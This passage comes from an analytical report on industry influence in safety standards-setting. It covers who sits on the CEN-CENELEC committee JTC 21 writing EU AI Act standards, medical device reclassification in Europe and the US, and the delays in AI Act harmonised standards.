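Who hosts a meeting is weaker evidence of influence. JTC 21 met in Microsoft's Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored its meeting in Turin that November. But European Commission officials pointed out in their *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that national bodies take turns to host and that a university provided the venue in Bath. Sponsorship shows that a company will spend money on the committee, but not that it changed the text.

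### Why some countries do better

Büthe and Mattli began with a puzzling difference between European and US firms. In a survey in 2001 and 2002, 95 percent of European firms and 87 percent of US firms expected standards to come increasingly from international bodies. But while 93 percent of the European firms agreed that standards *should* come first and foremost from that level, only 52 percent of the US firms did.

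They traced the difference to how each side organises its standards work at home. A European country usually has a single national standards body, with a hierarchy much like that of ISO or the IEC. That body has good reason to tell affected firms about a proposal, and its purpose is to produce a single national position. The United States has several hundred standards organisations, including some 300 trade associations, that compete for members and sell their own standards. They tend to share early news of an international project only with their members, and no overarching structure reconciles their views. US firms therefore often join projects late and disagree with one another in front of the other delegations.

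The survey drew 1,385 responses, a rate of 32 percent, from five industries in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and Britain. US firms reported more often than European ones that the first proposal for an international standard differed from their current practice. Both US and European firms rated involvement, especially early involvement, as by far the most important reason for success. Firms that took part more often also got their technical preferences accepted more often.

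Their book *The New Global Rulers* (2011) added a comparison with accounting rules, which they summarised in *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011) in The Regulatory Review. In accounting, the US institutions are the well-coordinated ones, and US interests tend to prevail. This reversal supports their explanation, because a difference in economic power alone should have favoured the same side in both fields. The whole project drew on surveys of more than 2,000 firms and over 200 interviews.

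The evidence is limited because firms judged their own success. A firm that expects to win also has more reason to attend, so success may partly explain involvement. Each country has one vote in the final stages, so Europe has many votes and the United States has one. The survey included medical device makers but no car or railway companies.

Still, the car and rail histories fit the pattern. German carmakers and suppliers had outlined the structure of ISO 26262 a year before the ISO working group first met. The rail manufacturers' association UNIFE had agreed on a number before the European Railway Agency made its recommendation.

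Accounts of the older car, rail and medical committees mostly list countries and organisations, and do not count members by employer. Corporate Europe Observatory cites a 2004 study of ISO standards in which industry and consultants together made up half the participants. Fewer than one in ten were academics or researchers, and 3 percent came from non-governmental organisations.

### Counting the members of JTC 21

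CEN and CENELEC do not publish the names of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee. It added people whom others clearly described as members, and a few from conference pages and similar sources. It found 143:

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
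| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the corporate members worked for European companies, most of which had one representative. Nearly a quarter worked for US companies. Microsoft, IBM and China's Huawei each had four current employees in the group.

The list relies on what people say about themselves online, and Corporate Europe Observatory could not confirm every name. It is also incomplete, with 143 names when the Commission counted more than 200 registered experts. If there were exactly 200, including everyone on the list, the combined share of corporations and consultancies could be anywhere from 39 to 68 percent, depending on who the other 57 were. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to suspect a bias, but consultants probably have more reason than civil servants to advertise their committee work.

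In January 2025 the European Commission acknowledged that most of the experts still came from industry, but in February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half. For the later claim, the Commission relied on a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group had launched in March 2025. The results are on an internal platform, so outsiders cannot check how many members answered or how the group defined its categories.

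The definition of "independents" could explain the whole difference. If the term includes consultants, the two counts may agree. In Corporate Europe Observatory's figures, corporations and consultancies together account for a 55 percent majority, but corporations alone account for 38 percent.

Consultants are hard to classify because they do not have to declare publicly who is paying them. During a JTC 21 meeting, participants hear only a speaker's name and country. Deloitte and Ernst & Young each have several people on the committee, and some of Corporate Europe Observatory's sources suggested that large companies pay consultants to speak for them in countries where they have no office. The sources were anonymous and did not identify any such contract. Requiring consultants to disclose their clients would settle the question and do little harm to those who have nothing to hide.

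### Funded seats for other interests

EU law gives four groups of interests a right to take part in European standards work, and the Commission pays an organisation to represent each of them:

| Organisation | Interest | Average EU grant per year |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small companies | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 |
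| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

These sums cover standards work on every subject, from toys to AI. The four organisations have no vote, but they can speak in the working groups. Some also lead parts of the work. SBS chairs the JTC 21 working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and ANEC has experts in every working group. ECOS mostly monitors the AI work without joining the technical discussions.

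The Commission says EU grants offset most of these organisations' costs, but participants described a heavier burden. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that collecting feedback while taking part in meetings was a full-time job, and an expert from another non-profit said getting access to documents had taken nine months. The four organisations also have no automatic right to attend ISO and IEC meetings, where much of the text originates. Several civil society participants nevertheless said they were making a positive difference in the working groups. The funding gives them a chance to be heard early, but only in Europe. Büthe and Mattli's respondents considered being heard early the most important condition for success.

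### The case for industry's role

Companies know how their products fail. Someone who has never designed a brake controller will struggle to say which tests would reveal a fault in it, and most failure records belong to manufacturers and operators. The Commission similarly told the Ombudsman that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes "highly technical profiles and industry expertise".

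Companies are also the main users of standards. A committee without them could write requirements that nobody knows how to meet. Companies could then ignore the standard, much as carmakers turned away from IEC 61508.

Consensus limits what any one company can do, because its competitors, suppliers and customers also take part. In JTC 21, for example, US technology companies pushed for the committee to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an existing standard for managing AI within an organisation, as its standard on quality management. A Microsoft employee had edited the international text and was also JTC 21's editor for the subject. Other experts objected that the standard covered organisations, while the AI Act covers products. The Commission found that it dealt with risks to the organisation rather than risks to people's health, safety and rights, which the Act covers. The committee agreed to go through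 the text line by line and depart from it where necessary, rather than adopt it as the companies wanted. The argument delayed the work by more than a year.

This is a good defence against the charge that one firm can dictate a standard, but it is weaker when a whole industry wants the same thing, such as a lower level for an expensive function, because competitors then have no reason to object. The argument from knowledge also depends on companies sharing what they know. Railway signalling suppliers, for instance, do not publish their failure records, and a company that keeps such data private offers the committee little more than its opinion.

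### A test for capture

To test whether companies weakened a standard for their own benefit, an outsider could compare two versions and list every change that reduces what a company must do, such as a lower level, a narrower scope or a requirement that became a recommendation. The outsider could then check whether the committee had new evidence for each change. This is a more direct test than counting committee members, which cannot show whether companies improved the standard or weakened it.

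A lower level can pass this test. Malm and colleagues redrew a machinery table so that it gave lower results, but they had trial ratings to justify the change. The lower scale for motorcycles in ISO 26262 is harder to judge, and an outsider would want to see the accident records or riding tests behind it. If the only reason is that motorcycle makers found ASIL D too expensive, the committee has made a decision about acceptable risk and should say so.

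The test needs some care in use:

- **Value judgements.** A society may decide to tolerate more or less risk without any new data. A public authority should make that decision openly, and the committee can then adjust the levels to match.
- **A low starting point.** If the first draft already favours industry, nothing has to move later. The outsider should also apply the first draft to cases whose level most experts already accept.
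- **Selective data.** A company can present the records that support a lower level and leave out the rest. The committee should ask for all failures over a fixed period.
- **Consistency.** If members accept an argument when it lowers a level, they should also accept it when it raises one.

An outsider who suspects capture also needs to know who proposed the change and what reasons they gave. This is difficult to find out at CEN and CENELEC, because their rules confine working documents to the organisations involved. Their code of conduct also limits what participants can reveal about who else took part and who those people worked for.

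### Two judgments on harmonised standards

Two rulings by the Court of Justice of the EU, the bloc's highest court, have weakened the argument that standards are a private matter. The first, *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), began as a dispute over whether aggregate, the crushed stone used in construction, met a harmonised standard. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU court for guidance. The judges held that they could interpret the standard because harmonised standards form part of EU law. According to EU Law Radar, they left national law to govern whether such a standard also adds terms to a private contract.

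The judgment also described the Commission's duties, including "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies' work and a check of each final draft before citation. The Commission has since revised its template for requesting standards and written new guidance for the officials who check them. Lawyers disagree about how broadly to interpret the ruling. The *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* (2024) interprets it narrowly, as a statement about the court's power to answer questions from national judges.

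The second judgment, *Public.Resource.Org v Commission*, came in March 2024. Two organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards that companies normally have to buy. The court ruled that an overriding public interest required the Commission to disclose them, because people must be able to read the law that applies to them.

This threatens part of the income that pays for standards work. According to Euronews (2024), the applicants' lawyers argued that national bodies would no longer be able to sell these documents for substantial sums. Michael Veale, a law professor, asked whether the Commission would start paying for standards to be written, license them or publish them itself. If sales fall and public money does not replace them, standards bodies may depend more on membership fees, which large companies can most easily afford.

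The judgment covered finished standards, so a reader can use it to find out what a level requires, but not who proposed the level or why. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) later noted that the court took no position on minutes, agendas or the names of participants.

### The complaint to the Ombudsman

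Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 (case 2025/1974/MIK). It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. The Commission already has similar rules for the expert groups that advise it on new laws.

The Commission replied that seven of its officials are registered as observers of JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the AI Act. They explain the law and warn the committee about problems, but they do not vote or draft. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards against a checklist of criteria such as clear requirements and reproducible tests. They found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope and how the standards fitted together. The Commission can refuse to cite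 a standard, and member states and the European Parliament can object after citation.

The Commission rejected most of the proposed disclosure. It argued that the 2024 judgment does not apply to drafts or minutes, because a draft has no legal effect until the Commission cites it in the *Official Journal*. It added that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. It also said it had no record of the experts' employers, because the committee's platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert.

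It objected to the expert-group rules because they require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applying that requirement to JTC 21 would exclude the companies that build AI systems, along with their expertise. The objection to that rule is sound, but it does not justify keeping members' employers secret, because a committee can include a Microsoft engineer and still publish that the engineer works for Microsoft.

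The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to her official summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She was satisfied that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve more of civil society. But she encouraged it to use its existing means to make the bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

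The finding concerns the Commission's conduct and does not settle whether JTC 21's membership is balanced. The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to act on her suggestions. But the Commission could build on its request for the AI standards, which already requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have involved small companies and other interests. A future request could also require them to publish each expert's employer, any client the expert represents, and the reasons for every change to a level.

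## Changing a level after publication

Once a scheme is in use, people find products that it grades too low or too high. Working groups rarely publish their reasons for changing a level. Changes to the legal classes of medical devices are easier to study, because lawmakers and regulators set those classes and explain most changes in public.

### Implants in Europe's highest class

The 1993 European rules put breast implants in class IIb, the second highest. In 1998 a group of women with silicone gel implants petitioned the European Parliament, which ordered a study. According to the European Commission's *Community and National Measures in Relation to Breast Implants* (2001), the researchers found no scientific evidence that the implants caused disease, but they did find problems with the product itself. Silicone seeped through intact shells, scar tissue tightened around implants, and shells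 ruptured.

The European Commission announced in November 2001 that it would move breast implants from class IIb to class III. France and the United Kingdom made the formal request, and the change became law in February 2003. In class IIb, the notified body could approve a company's quality system and only spot-check its designs, but in class III it had to examine each product's design file. *Commission Directive 2003/12/EC* (2003) gives this examination as the reason for the change and cites no failure rates.

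In November 2002 the same two governments asked the Commission to move total joint replacements to class III as well. The British regulator was worried about the performance of hip implants, according to FDAnews' *New EC Rule Addresses Hip, Knee and Shoulder Joint Replacements*. Lawyers for Eucomed, the European device makers' association, pointed out in Oppenheimer's *Reclassification of Medical Devices* (2003) that the law required a "duly substantiated" request, but the governments had sent two pages with no data. Eucomed also believed that failures depended more on the surgeon, the technique and the patient than on the design, so stricter review of designs would not prevent them. The lawyers suggested that having the EU's scientific committee take up the question could gain time, because it would give the member states a reason to postpone their vote.

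Eucomed's demand for evidence was fair, whatever its motive.

The Commission went ahead in August 2005, but only for hips, knees and shoulders. It argued in *Commission Directive 2005/50/EC* (2005) that hips and knees bear weight and need repeat surgery more often than other joints. Surgeons were operating on more young people, whose implants had to last longer, and manufacturers often had no long-term data when they began selling a product. Small changes to trouble-free designs had sometimes led to early failure. The Commission attributed the higher risk to "the device itself", which contradicts Eucomed, but again gave no figures.

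Clinica's *European industry voices anger over joint reclassification Directive* reported that Eucomed voiced frustration when the directive appeared. In The Gray Sheet's *International In Brief*, Ibim Tariah of BSI's certification business called breast implants "a test case" that involved few manufacturers, whereas the joint directive affected some of the world's largest device companies. This may help explain why makers of breast implants had 13 months from the directive to get existing products reassessed, while makers of joints had four or five years.

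The 2017 regulation that replaced the 1993 rules put nearly all joint replacements in class III, including partial ones.

Two scandals in 2010 showed the limits of a higher class. French inspectors visiting the Poly Implant Prothèse factory discovered that the company had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. The implants had been in class III for more than six years, but reviewers cannot tell from a design file that a company is using a different material. In the same year DePuy recalled its ASR hip, which had a metal ball and a metal socket, after data from the British register of joint operations had shown that about one patient in eight needed a repeat operation within five years. Nobody knows how many bad designs the reviews stopped, so these cases do not prove that the stricter class was useless.

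### Software under Rule 11

Rule 11 of the 2017 regulation gave software the separate rule that the 1993 rules had lacked:

| What the software does | Class |
|---|---|
| Informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
| The same, if a decision could cause serious deterioration or surgery | IIb |
| The same, if a decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration | III |
| Monitors processes in the body | IIa |
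| Monitors vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger | IIb |
| Anything else | I |

Read literally, the rule moves the insulin calculator from class I to class III, because a wrong dose can kill. The likelihood of a wrong dose does not affect the class. The rule also covers much less dangerous products, since almost any medical app informs some decision about treatment. The law firm Gleiss Lutz describes the rule as heavily criticised and says it leaves virtually no medical software in class I.

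The regulation took effect in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic. The EU had too few notified bodies for all the products that now needed their review, and lawmakers feared hospitals would run short of devices. The European Parliament (2024) noted that the EU had extended the deadlines several times to help companies adapt and to keep products on the market.

Software that was lawfully in class I before May 2021 can now stay on sale until the end of 2028 if the manufacturer applied to a notified body by May 2024 and does not significantly change the software's design or purpose. The insulin calculator could therefore keep its old class for more than eleven years after lawmakers decided to raise it. A company may also put off significant improvements to its app to keep the extension.

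### High-risk devices on the lighter American route

In the United States, class III status at first had little practical effect on some types of device already on the market. The 1976 law put them in class III, but manufacturers could keep selling them, and could add similar products through the 510(k) route, until FDA issued a regulation requiring full approval for that type.

FDA was slow to write these regulations. In 1990 Congress gave it until December 1995 to review the remaining types and decide which should stay in class III, but FDA missed the deadline. Congress's auditors reported in January 2009 that FDA had cleared 228 submissions for class III devices through 510(k) in the five fiscal years to 2007. In 2011, 35 years after the original law, the Institute of Medicine found that the work was still unfinished.

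FDA had begun a new push in 2009 to settle the remaining types, of which there were about 25. In 2012 Congress made this easier by letting it use an administrative order instead of a full regulation, though it still had to consult a panel and take public comments. The decisions that followed went in both directions:

- **Automated defibrillators.** FDA received about 72,000 reports of failures between January 2005 and September 2014. It required full approval in early 2015.
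- **Metal-on-metal hips.** FDA proposed full approval in January 2013 and required it in February 2016, more than five years after the ASR recall.
- **Electroconvulsive therapy.** In December 2018 FDA moved the equipment to class II for catatonia and some severe depression. It kept other uses in class III and required full approval for them.

The 1995 deadline failed partly because the devices stayed on the lighter route after it passed, which suited the manufacturers and saved FDA a great deal of work. If the route had closed automatically, manufacturers would have had a strong reason to submit their data early. But a delay at FDA could then have taken defibrillators off the market, and patients would have died without them.

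### Two revisions of software grades

Under the first edition of IEC 62304, the standard for medical software, only a hardware safeguard could lower the software's class, and only by one step. A 2015 amendment lets developers count any safeguard outside the software, including a separate software system or a check by medical staff. If the remaining risk is acceptable, the software drops directly to class A, the lowest.

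The software for an insulin pump with a mechanical limit on each dose could therefore be in class A instead of class B, if the limit makes the remaining risk acceptable. The committee partly offset this by adding requirements to class A, such as testing the complete software system. It also wrote a separate procedure for software already on sale, in which the manufacturer reviews the product's record in use, compares its documents with the standard and fills gaps according to the risk.

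The FDA uses its own grades to decide how much documentation a company must submit about its software. From 2005 it had three "levels of concern": minor, moderate and major. In June 2023 it replaced them with two documentation levels, basic and enhanced. A company must submit enhanced documentation if a software failure could create a probable risk of death or serious injury.

Both revisions made the scheme simpler for many companies, but they treat safeguards in opposite ways. FDA wants the risk assessed before any safeguard is counted, so the same insulin pump needs enhanced documentation however good its mechanical limit is. The difference makes sense because the grades serve different purposes. A developer can reasonably spend less effort on software that something else keeps in check, but a reviewer should not give the company credit for a safeguard before seeing the evidence for it.

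### The proposal to lower European classes

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to revise the 2017 regulation. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would put some devices in lower classes, including reusable surgical instruments, accessories to active implants and software. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), the main benefit for manufacturers is that devices in the lowest class would no longer need a notified body.

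Lawyers disagree about what the new Rule 11 would do. A&O Shearman expects that significantly more software could be in class I. *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*, in Solicitors Journal, calls the changes modest and says almost all medical software would still be in class IIa or higher. RAPS reported that a Commission official told a conference the aim was to match the class to the clinical risk and avoid putting software in a higher class than it needs. The drafters could settle the question by grading the same 20 apps under the old and new wording and publishing both results.

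The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, because it thought one was unnecessary and would take too long. It relied on an evaluation of the current rules, which found that they were making devices safer but at a high and often disproportionate cost. The evaluation also found that some niche and innovative products had become harder to get. The Commission estimated that all its simplifications would save more than €3 billion a year. It also invited comments and received 427 valid submissions, of which 61 percent came from companies and business associations and one came from a consumer organisation.

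A patient who cannot get a device may be worse off than one with a less thoroughly checked device, so availability is a legitimate reason to revise the rules. But high costs do not show that a particular product is in the wrong class. When the Commission wanted to move reusable surgical instruments up from class I to class IIa in 2005, the US trade association AdvaMed complained that the Commission had not published its "rationale, analysis or scientific data" (Healio, 2005). The EU left the instruments in class I. A proposal to lower a class should also be supported by a published rationale and data.

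The most vocal opposition has come from the testing industry. The German association TÜV-Verband warned that fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, so it has an interest in keeping them, just as manufacturers have in avoiding them. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* instead proposes leaving the requirements in place and giving manufacturers with a proven record of quality and safety fewer checks and lower fees.

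The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament's health committee voted on it on 3 December 2026 and kept most of the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The member states adopted their own position in the Council on 8 December. Parliament and the Council must now agree on a common text.

### Who can ask for a change, and with what evidence

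Under the 1993 directive, only a member state could ask the Commission to reclassify a device. The women with breast implants had to persuade Parliament first, and the new law came almost five years after their petitions. The 2017 regulation also lets the Commission act on its own initiative. The regulation requires a public health reason based on new scientific evidence or on information from incident reports and market checks. A two-page letter without data would therefore probably fail today.

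In the United States, anyone with an interest may petition FDA to change a device's class based on new information. This is more open, but companies hold most of the data and have the most to gain from a lower class. A regulator that waits for petitions will therefore tend to hear about devices graded too high, and has to look for those graded too low itself.

Incident reports help with this search, but they are a poor measure of risk on their own. The 72,000 reports about defibrillators do not give a failure rate because they omit the occasions when the devices worked. Reports can also be missing or duplicated. A register of every operation, like the one used to identify the problems with the ASR hip, provides both the number of failures and the total number of operations. A committee that wants to revise its levels later should decide at the start who will collect these figures.

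A standards committee can also set a date for reviewing its levels. ISO committees review each standard at least every five years and decide whether to confirm, revise or withdraw it. The European Commission has promised to evaluate its medical device rules again five years after its changes take effect. A review date is more useful if the rules also state what happens when the reviewers don't reach a decision.

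### Products already on sale

A higher class rarely applies to everything at once. The three European increases had these dates:

| Product | Law adopted | New products must comply | Existing products must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast implants | February 2003 | September 2003 | March 2004 |
| Hips, knees and shoulders | August 2005 | September 2007 | September 2009 or 2010 |
| Software formerly in class I | April 2017 | May 2021 | End of 2028 |

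The two dates for joints depend on how a product was originally certified. Products certified under full quality assurance had until 2009. Another group had until 2010, and surgeons could keep implanting stock that the manufacturer had sold by then. None of these laws set requirements for implants already inside patients.

A short transition protects people sooner but works only if there are enough assessors. Notified bodies could review a few manufacturers' breast implants in a year, but not every medical app in Europe. Regulators can stagger the deadlines, starting with the most dangerous products. The EU did this for many devices that already had certificates, giving most of those in the highest class a year less than the others. But software that moved up from class I has a single deadline, so an insulin calculator now in class III has as long to comply as an app in class IIa.

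## Writing the AI Act's standards for high-risk systems

EU lawmakers themselves set the classes for AI systems, as they had for medical devices. The AI Act of 2024 defines which systems are high-risk, and JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes standards that show companies how to meet the Act's requirements for those systems. The committee cannot move a system into or out of the high-risk class, but it has to decide what to require across a class that includes products as different as a lift door and a tool that ranks job applicants.

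### Two ways into the high-risk class

The Act bans a few practices, regulates high-risk systems closely, requires some other systems to be transparent and leaves the rest alone. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research guide last updated in October 2026, explains that the high-risk class has two definitions.

One category of high-risk AI systems is based on the EU product laws listed in Annex I of the Act, including those on lifts, toys and medical devices. A system is in this category if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs an independent assessment before sale.

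A system can also be high-risk because of its use. Annex III lists these uses under eight headings, and they include school admissions, hiring, credit scoring, policing and border control. A provider, the company that develops or sells the system, can claim an exemption if the system poses no significant risk, for example because it only sorts documents by language. The provider must document this assessment before the sale and enter the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask to see the assessment.

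Lawmakers found the original definition of "safety component" too unclear and replaced it in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). A component now counts as one if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only adds convenience or efficiency does not count. In a lift, AI that stops the doors from closing on someone is a safety component, but AI that sends lifts to the busiest floors is one only if its failure could hurt a passenger.

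The provider states the intended purpose, so it has some influence over the class, as device manufacturers do. The test of what happens after a failure limits that influence, because the provider cannot change the result by describing its product differently.

### One set of requirements for the whole class

JTC 21 is writing a single set of requirements for high-risk systems, whereas the committee behind IEC 61508 wrote four sets, one for each safety integrity level. JTC 21 has divided its drafts by subject, such as logging or human oversight, and its draft on risk management adds no levels.

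With a single high-risk class, companies and regulators avoid the arguments over borderline cases that occur between ASIL C and D. But the decision about whether a system is high-risk matters far more, because high-risk systems have to meet every requirement and other systems almost none. The committee also has to write requirements that are strict enough for software that controls a ventilator but still make sense for software that grades exams.

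The Act's rule on quality management lets providers adjust their effort to the size of their company rather than the danger of the product. The 2026 amendment extended this and other concessions to somewhat larger companies. Providers must still keep "the degree of rigour and the level of protection required", so a small company cannot use its size to justify an unsafe product. A SIL scheme has no adjustment for company size, so a small supplier of a SIL 3 controller does the same work as a large one.

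In March 2023 the German initiative appliedAI tried to classify 106 AI systems used in business under the draft AI Act. It classed 18 percent as high-risk and 42 percent as not high-risk, but could not decide about the other 40 percent, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18 to 58 percent.

The law has changed twice since then. The final text of 2024 added the exemption for Annex III systems without significant risk, and the 2026 amendment narrowed the definition of a safety component. Both changes probably moved some of the undecided systems out of the high-risk class, but they created new terms to interpret. Several teams could regrade the same 106 systems under the current text to test whether the rules have become clearer and whether different readers agree. The first trial could not test agreement because it produced only one set of answers.

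### The Commission's request and the drafts

In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI, and it updated the request in June 2025. The European Commission lists ten areas:

- risk management
- quality and governance of data
- logging
- transparency for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management
- conformity assessment, the process of checking that a system complies

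Each harmonised standard will have an annex that matches its clauses to the articles of the Act. JTC 21 is also preparing StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, a guide to how the standards fit together. The guide will contain no requirements and give no presumption of conformity.

Only the standard on quality management is finished. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first published standard in support of the Act. It applies to the provider's organisation, in any sector, and requires documented procedures for the whole life of an AI system. BSI lists design, data management, testing, technical documentation, monitoring after sale and the handling of changes among the activities these procedures cover. A company that makes hiring software would, for instance, need a procedure for deciding when a retrained model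 needs new tests, but the standard sets no minimum accuracy for the model.

The draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, comes closest to the work of the older committees. SIS, the Swedish standards body, says in its notice *Detaljer om förslaget* (2026) that the draft helps providers identify hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, control them and check that the controls work. The draft covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and ETUC noted that it explicitly considers the needs of vulnerable people.

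Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, lists the main drafts. The table adds their progress up to the autumn of 2026:

| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in July, cited in October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Sent to enquiry in May |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Sent to enquiry in May |
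| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Sent to enquiry in May |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | In development |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | In development |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | In development |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of data | In development |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In development |

### Why the international standards did not fit

JTC 21 could have saved time by adopting international texts. ISO and IEC already had a standard for managing AI within an organisation, ISO/IEC 42001, and ISO had general guidelines on risk management, ISO 31000. The Commission prefers international standards where they fit the law, and companies that sell worldwide would rather follow one text than two.

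The main difficulty was the meaning of "risk". ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, meaning the organisation's objectives. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text of the Act, which defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Suppose a hiring tool unfairly rejects older applicants. Under ISO 31000, the company might worry about a lawsuit or a loss of good candidates, and see little risk if nobody is likely to notice. Under the Act, the harm to the applicants counts whether or not it affects the company.

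ISO 31000 also gives guidance, not requirements, so an assessor has nothing definite to check a product against. The scope of prEN 18228, reproduced in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, avoids the confusion by stating that the document is not for managing risks that organisations face.

ISO/IEC 42001 also focused on the organisation, which led to the long dispute in JTC 21 over quality management. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, reported in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the AI Office indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the Act. ETUC reported that by September 2024 JTC 21 had declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC.

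*Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan*, from the Commission's research service, found that the international standards under consideration already covered part of the Act's requirements. But with separate European drafts, a company that sells in Europe and Asia may have to follow two standards on the same subject. For example, ISO and IEC are writing a standard on AI logging while JTC 21 writes another.

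### Acceptable risk without a number

Article 9 of the Act requires providers to reduce risks until they judge the remaining risk acceptable, but it gives no figure for acceptable risk. The draft standard prEN 18228 requires each provider to set "objective criteria for risk acceptability" and also "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

The committees that wrote IEC 61508 and ISO 21448 also left others to decide how much risk is acceptable. That decision is harder for risks to fundamental rights, because people disagree about what to measure as well as how much risk to accept.

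Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 10 percent of qualified men and 14 percent of qualified women. One provider allows the two rates to differ by up to 5 percentage points, so the tool passes. Under another provider's criterion, that neither rate may be more than 1.25 times the other, the same tool fails because the women's rate is 1.4 times the men's. Both criteria are objective in that anyone with the data can check them. A court might still find the tool discriminatory, whichever criterion the provider used.

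A common number would prevent providers from choosing whichever criterion their products already meet, and would make products easier to compare. But a committee of engineers has no obvious authority to decide how much unequal treatment is acceptable, and a figure that suits hiring may be wrong for policing. Companies might also stop improving once they reach the number, which was Redmill's complaint about the rail targets.

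The committee could stop short of setting a limit and still require providers to choose their criteria before testing, explain their choice and report results separately for the groups most likely to be harmed. An assessor could then see whether a provider had changed its criteria to fit its results. This matters more once the Commission has cited the standard, because following it then gives a presumption of conformity.

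### Two missed deadlines

CEN and CENELEC missed the first request's deadline of April 2025 and the updated request's extended deadline of August 2025. JTC 21 planned to send the logging draft to enquiry in February 2025 but sent it in May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026). iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) shows that the cybersecurity draft was more than eight months late.

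Adam Leon Smith attributed the delay to the number and complexity of the standards, the difficulty of reaching consensus in an unusually large and varied committee, and a lack of established practice to write down. The last reason is the most serious, because the Commission had asked for standards on subjects that had no accepted methods. The drafters of IEC 61508 could at least rank techniques that programmers had used for years.

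Kilian and colleagues heard similar concerns about the schedule, and also concerns about the cost to small companies, in 23 interviews for a 2025 study. People who will have to follow the rules have a reason to want more time, so the interviews are better evidence of what the difficulties are than of how long the work should take.

Standards are often late in Europe. Smith mentions machinery, medical devices and a cement standard whose revision has taken more than a decade. He also gives the example of radio equipment. Until the EU had harmonised standards for some cybersecurity duties in 2025, nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an expensive assessment by a notified body instead of assessing their own products.

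### The October 2025 package

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC met from 14 to 16 October 2025 and agreed on exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes these measures. The boards asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the work. This group would finish the six most delayed drafts and send them to the working groups for information and final comments. If a draft passed the enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without the usual formal vote.

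Under the package, JTC 21 leaves comments from the enquiry for the next version of the standard instead of revising the draft first. A national body that finds a serious gap can therefore vote against the draft or accept it and hope for a later correction, but it cannot make its support conditional on a fix before publication.

The package also gives the small drafting group more power, because the working groups see the text only when it is nearly finished. The European Ombudsman did not ask for more openness about this work until November 2026, after the first standard had taken effect.

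In their statement, CEN and CENELEC responded to concerns about openness by saying that they had consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers and other interests, that the working groups would see every draft, and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone. They called the measures temporary and promised that JTC 21 would start on the next versions immediately after publication.

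This is a reasonable defence of the speed, since companies without a standard would have had to interpret the Act alone. It is a weaker defence of the text's quality. A first edition can stay in use for years, and a provider that has built its procedures around it will have a reason to oppose changes. CEN and CENELEC could reduce that risk by publishing the unresolved comments with each standard, so that users know which clauses the committee expects to revisit.

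### New dates and the state of the drafts

Lawmakers gave the delayed standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect in July 2026, changed the dates:

| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

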